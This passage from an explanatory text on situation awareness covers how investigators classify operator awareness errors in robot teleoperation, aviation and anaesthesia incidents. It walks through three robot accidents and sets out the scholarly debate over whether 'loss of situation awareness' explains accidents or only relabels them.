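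The counts also depend on what people report. People can report only what they noticed, and they usually write a short account of the medical or technical events. A wrong prediction may not appear in that account unless the writer mentions having expected something else. Schulz and colleagues cite evidence that staff are less likely to report emergencies and severe complications that could lead to a lawsuit. The scheme's staff also delete details that could identify someone. The researchers excluded reports about general problems, such as faulty organisation, because these went beyond one person's awareness. This was reasonable for their question, but it makes individual errors look more common among incidents than they are.

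Neither study can show how much awareness errors increase the risk of an accident, because neither includes uneventful work. If anaesthetists also overlook something in 80 per cent of operations that go well, finding an error in 80 per cent of incidents explains very little. A robot company that wants to know whether an error is dangerous should also classify errors the same way in a random sample of ordinary runs.

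### Finding the first mismatch

An investigator who only needs to understand one incident can put off choosing a class until the sequence of events is clear.

1. Establish what was true from the robot's records, including its position, camera angle, autonomy mode and sensor readings.
2. Reconstruct what the interface showed, preferably from a recording of the screen. A reading in the robot's log does not prove that the operator could see it.
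3. Find out what the operator attended to, using eye tracking if available, and otherwise camera changes, button presses and remarks to colleagues.
4. Work out what the operator believed and expected. Interview the operator before showing them the logs, which could change what they remember.
5. Start at a moment when the operator's beliefs were still correct and go forward to the first mismatch.
6. Look for a design change that would have prevented the mismatch or exposed it before it did harm, and try it on other operators.

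The fourth step is the hardest, but the operator's commands provide some evidence. Suppose the camera points 90 degrees to the left and shows open floor. An operator who knows this and wants to reach the open floor will turn the robot left first, while one who believes the camera faces forward will push the stick straight ahead. An operator who wanted to go somewhere else could give the same command, so it needs support from an interview or something the operator said at the time.

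Reviewing the recording in chronological order matters because an investigator who starts with the crash already knows which reading was important. It also lets the investigator see the other three robots, the ringing telephone and the false alarm that the operator had to deal with.

Investigators should also record what ended a mistaken belief, especially in near misses. In one of Schulz and colleagues' cases, a patient on a ventilating bag was breathing out no measurable carbon dioxide. The anaesthetist assumed the airway was blocked and tried to force air in. A senior colleague then looked through a bronchoscope, a thin camera for the airways, and found that the breathing tube was in the gullet. The missing carbon dioxide fitted both explanations, but the bronchoscope showed which was correct. An outside camera might likewise help an operator distinguish between possible reasons why a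 robot will not move.

### Three robot accidents

The table applies the procedure to the camera left pointing sideways in 2002, the Plexiglas panel and the Predator B crash near Nogales.

| Question | Off-centre camera | Plexiglas panel | Nogales |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was true? | The camera pointed 90 degrees left | A clear panel blocked the way | The second console's lever would stop the engine |
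| What did the interface show? | Video, without a reminder of the camera's direction | An open path in the video, and an obstacle on a separate map | The lever's position, but not what it would do |
| What did the operator attend to? | Probably the video | The video, and perhaps the map | Two other items on the checklist |
| What did the operator believe? | The camera faced forward | The way was clear | The aircraft would fly on after the transfer |
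| Where was the first mismatch? | Camera direction, on driving off | The obstacle, when the robot stopped | The lever's effect, just before the transfer |
| Possible classes | Forgotten or unavailable (both Level 1) | Not observed (Level 1) or wrong mental model (Level 2) | Not observed (Level 1) or incomplete mental model (Level 2) |
| What could have broken the chain? | Drawing the video at the camera's angle to a model of the robot | Marking the sonar obstacle in the video | Blocking a transfer that would stop a running engine |

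All three cases fit two classes. The operator in 2002 turned the camera and then forgot having done so, a lapse of memory. The interface also gave no reminder, so the information was unavailable when it was needed. Both descriptions are true, but "forgotten" suggests training the operator, while "unavailable" suggests changing the display. It is better to record both, because an investigator who must choose one can end up deciding who gets the blame without learning anything more about the accident.

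Either class of error could explain the Plexiglas case. An eye tracker might have shown whether the expert ever looked at the map. The remedy hardly depends on which explanation is right, because a mark in the video that identifies the sonar is easier both to notice and to interpret.

After his first error, the Nogales pilot mistook a stopped engine for a frozen console (Level 2) and expected the aircraft to climb once it lost contact (Level 3). An investigator following the German coding rule would have recorded only the Level 1 error. That error is a reason to add the lever interlock, but the reasons for a distinctive engine-out alarm come from the later errors. Investigators should therefore continue past the first error and ask what could have corrected each one.

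### Does "loss of awareness" explain an accident?

The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that blaming an accident on lost situation awareness can be circular, renaming the accident instead of explaining it. For example, an investigator might say that an operator drove a robot into a wall because the operator had lost situation awareness, when the only evidence of that loss is the collision.

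Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) developed this into a general criticism in *Human factors and folk models*, with complacency about automation as their main example. They argue that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking the first down into things researchers can measure. They also argue that no evidence can prove the concepts wrong, and that people readily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They recommend paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do.

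The first draft of an incident report should describe what the operator did. "The operator drove with the camera 90 degrees off-centre" is more useful than "the operator lost awareness", and investigators can check it against a log. But behaviour alone doesn't always show what to change. A better view would help an operator who overlooked a car but not one who saw it and took a chance, so the investigator also has to ask what the operator believed.

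Hindsight is a more serious objection, because after an accident anyone can find something the operator did not know. Suppose a display has 40 items and an operator can check 10 of them in a minute. If each item is equally likely to be the crucial one, then in three accidents out of four the operator won't have checked it during the last minute. An investigator could record "data not observed" each time, even though nobody could have checked all 40 items in that time.

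The label can have legal consequences too. In 2010, a British coroner gave a verdict on an American air strike that had killed three British soldiers in Afghanistan. The coroner found that the aircrew had lost "situational awareness" and mistaken another village for their target. The mistaken village is the useful part of that finding, because it leads to questions about how the crew located the village and how they could have checked. Critics of the concept say that in a 2013 Canadian criminal case, the prosecution successfully argued that an operator had failed in his duty to maintain awareness.

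Schulz and colleagues share some of this concern. They say the errors they studied occur in individuals but are not necessarily caused by them, and warn that the classification usually can't show whether a person was responsible. What a person knows from training is fixed when the emergency begins, and a person with a false belief can't feel that it is false. A fair investigation therefore has to establish what information was available and how heavy the workload was.

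### The defence

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, replied that researchers have run many experiments on situation awareness. They can measure it through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can treat it separately from performance. The paper also argues that the concept can be refuted, because it makes predictions that can fail.

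Their reply avoids circular reasoning if awareness is measured before the outcome. A tester can freeze a simulation, ask 40 operators where the camera points, and then let them drive. If those who answered wrongly hit no more walls than the others, the prediction that this piece of awareness is linked to collisions has failed. The reply does little to help an investigator who has no measurement from before the accident and infers the loss of awareness from the crash.

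Endsley argued in 2015 that critics had misunderstood her model, and Wickens (2015), in a commentary titled *Situation Awareness*, agreed. He strongly endorsed the concept's practical usefulness, but stressed that awareness is different from choosing and acting, and that Level 3 is important and difficult. Other commentators objected that a large number of studies proves little when the model itself determines what counts as data. Theories in physics also determine what to measure, but physicists deal with this by making predictions that could turn out wrong. It is fair to ask whether awareness researchers do this consistently. Bakdash and colleagues' criticism of Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis is a recent version of this objection, because measures that are counted only when they correlate with performance are bound to show a correlation.

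*Situational Awareness and General Aviation Accidents* examines 94 US accident reports in which an NTSB investigator mentioned situational awareness. The investigators used the term consistently, mainly for aircraft that had unintentionally hit each other, a man-made object or the ground. But the same pattern would appear if they simply applied the term whenever a pilot hit something by accident, as critics suspect they do. The study also found that a larger share of the fatal accidents happened at night, in cloud or in poor visibility. Those conditions are more useful to a designer than the label because they indicate what the pilots could not see.

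### Does awareness belong to the whole system?

A third group of researchers keeps the concept but doesn't confine it to one person's mind. *Is situation awareness all in the mind?* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2010) compares three views. Psychologists look for awareness in a person's mind, engineers look for it in displays and other objects people use, and systems researchers look for it in the interaction between the two. The paper favours the third view, called distributed situation awareness, in which researchers study the people and machines together as one system.

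Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015) argued from this position in *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker's objection that the concept of situation awareness helps courts to blame operators. They write that they would agree with him if awareness meant what he takes it to mean, which treats the operator as a broken component. In their view, systems, rather than individual operators, lose situation awareness.

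Endsley replies that a display holds information but isn't aware of anything. She also objects that, on the distributed view, awareness would be good enough as long as the necessary knowledge existed somewhere in the system. Supporters of that view say this misreads them, because they care about how the parts of the system work together.

In one of Schulz and colleagues' cases, an elderly patient with dementia had fallen out of bed and cut his head. While the team stitched the wound, a medical student noticed that the patient had no neck collar and was in pain when someone moved his head, but didn't mention it. A scan later showed fractures of the top two neck vertebrae. The information was in the room but did not reach the people treating him, so Endsley is right that its presence was not enough. A systems researcher would reply that the failure was in communication between the student and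 the team, and that investigating only the surgeon's awareness would have missed it. Both are correct, and both would want to make it easier for students to speak up.

Similarly, in the Plexiglas case, the robot's sonar had detected the panel, but the expert did not know about it. One can say that the expert lacked awareness or that the system failed to pass the sonar's information to the expert. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but the second directs more attention to the display.

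The two views differ more in practice when several people share the work. Suppose a dispatcher knows that a street is closed, the fleet's software tracks each robot's battery level, and an operator knows why robot 3 has stopped. An investigator who tests only the operator will find that he or she doesn't know about the closure or the battery levels. Neither gap is a fault if the dispatcher routes robots around the closure and the software sends them home to charge. But if the operator takes over and chooses a new route, he or she needs both facts, and the investigator should check whether the takeover screen showed them.

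Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-Science*, recommend choosing an individual, team or system model to suit the problem. This is sensible, as long as "the system lost awareness" doesn't simply replace "the operator lost awareness" as a label. The new label is just as circular if the only evidence is the crash, and it can make it harder to find the person or company who should have fixed the display.

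The dispute continues. In a 2015 commentary, *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!*, Flach contrasted theories about structures in the mind with theories about how the mind adapts to the demands of a situation, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, criticise treating people as components of a system. Without settling the dispute, an investigator can use Flach's contrast by asking what the job required before asking what the operator knew. For example, an operator needs to know the robot's width to drive through a 70-cm gap but not to cross an empty car park, so not looking it up in the car park isn't an error.

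### Writing a finding that evidence can refute

A report can keep "loss of situation awareness" as a heading for the part of the accident it describes. US pilot test standards use the concept more demandingly, requiring applicants to be able to describe their present situation at any time during the flight, including the weather, terrain, traffic and fuel. The examiner can check the answer against the instruments and the view outside.

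A finding about a robot accident should be equally easy to check. For the competition robot, it might be: "The camera pointed 90 degrees to the left. The screen did not show this. The operator believed the camera faced forward and drove towards what was in the picture." Evidence could disprove each sentence. The log might show a different angle, a screen recording might show an indicator, or the operator might have said, just before driving, that the camera was still turned. In that last case, a clearer indicator would have made no difference, and the investigator would have to find out why the operator drove on.
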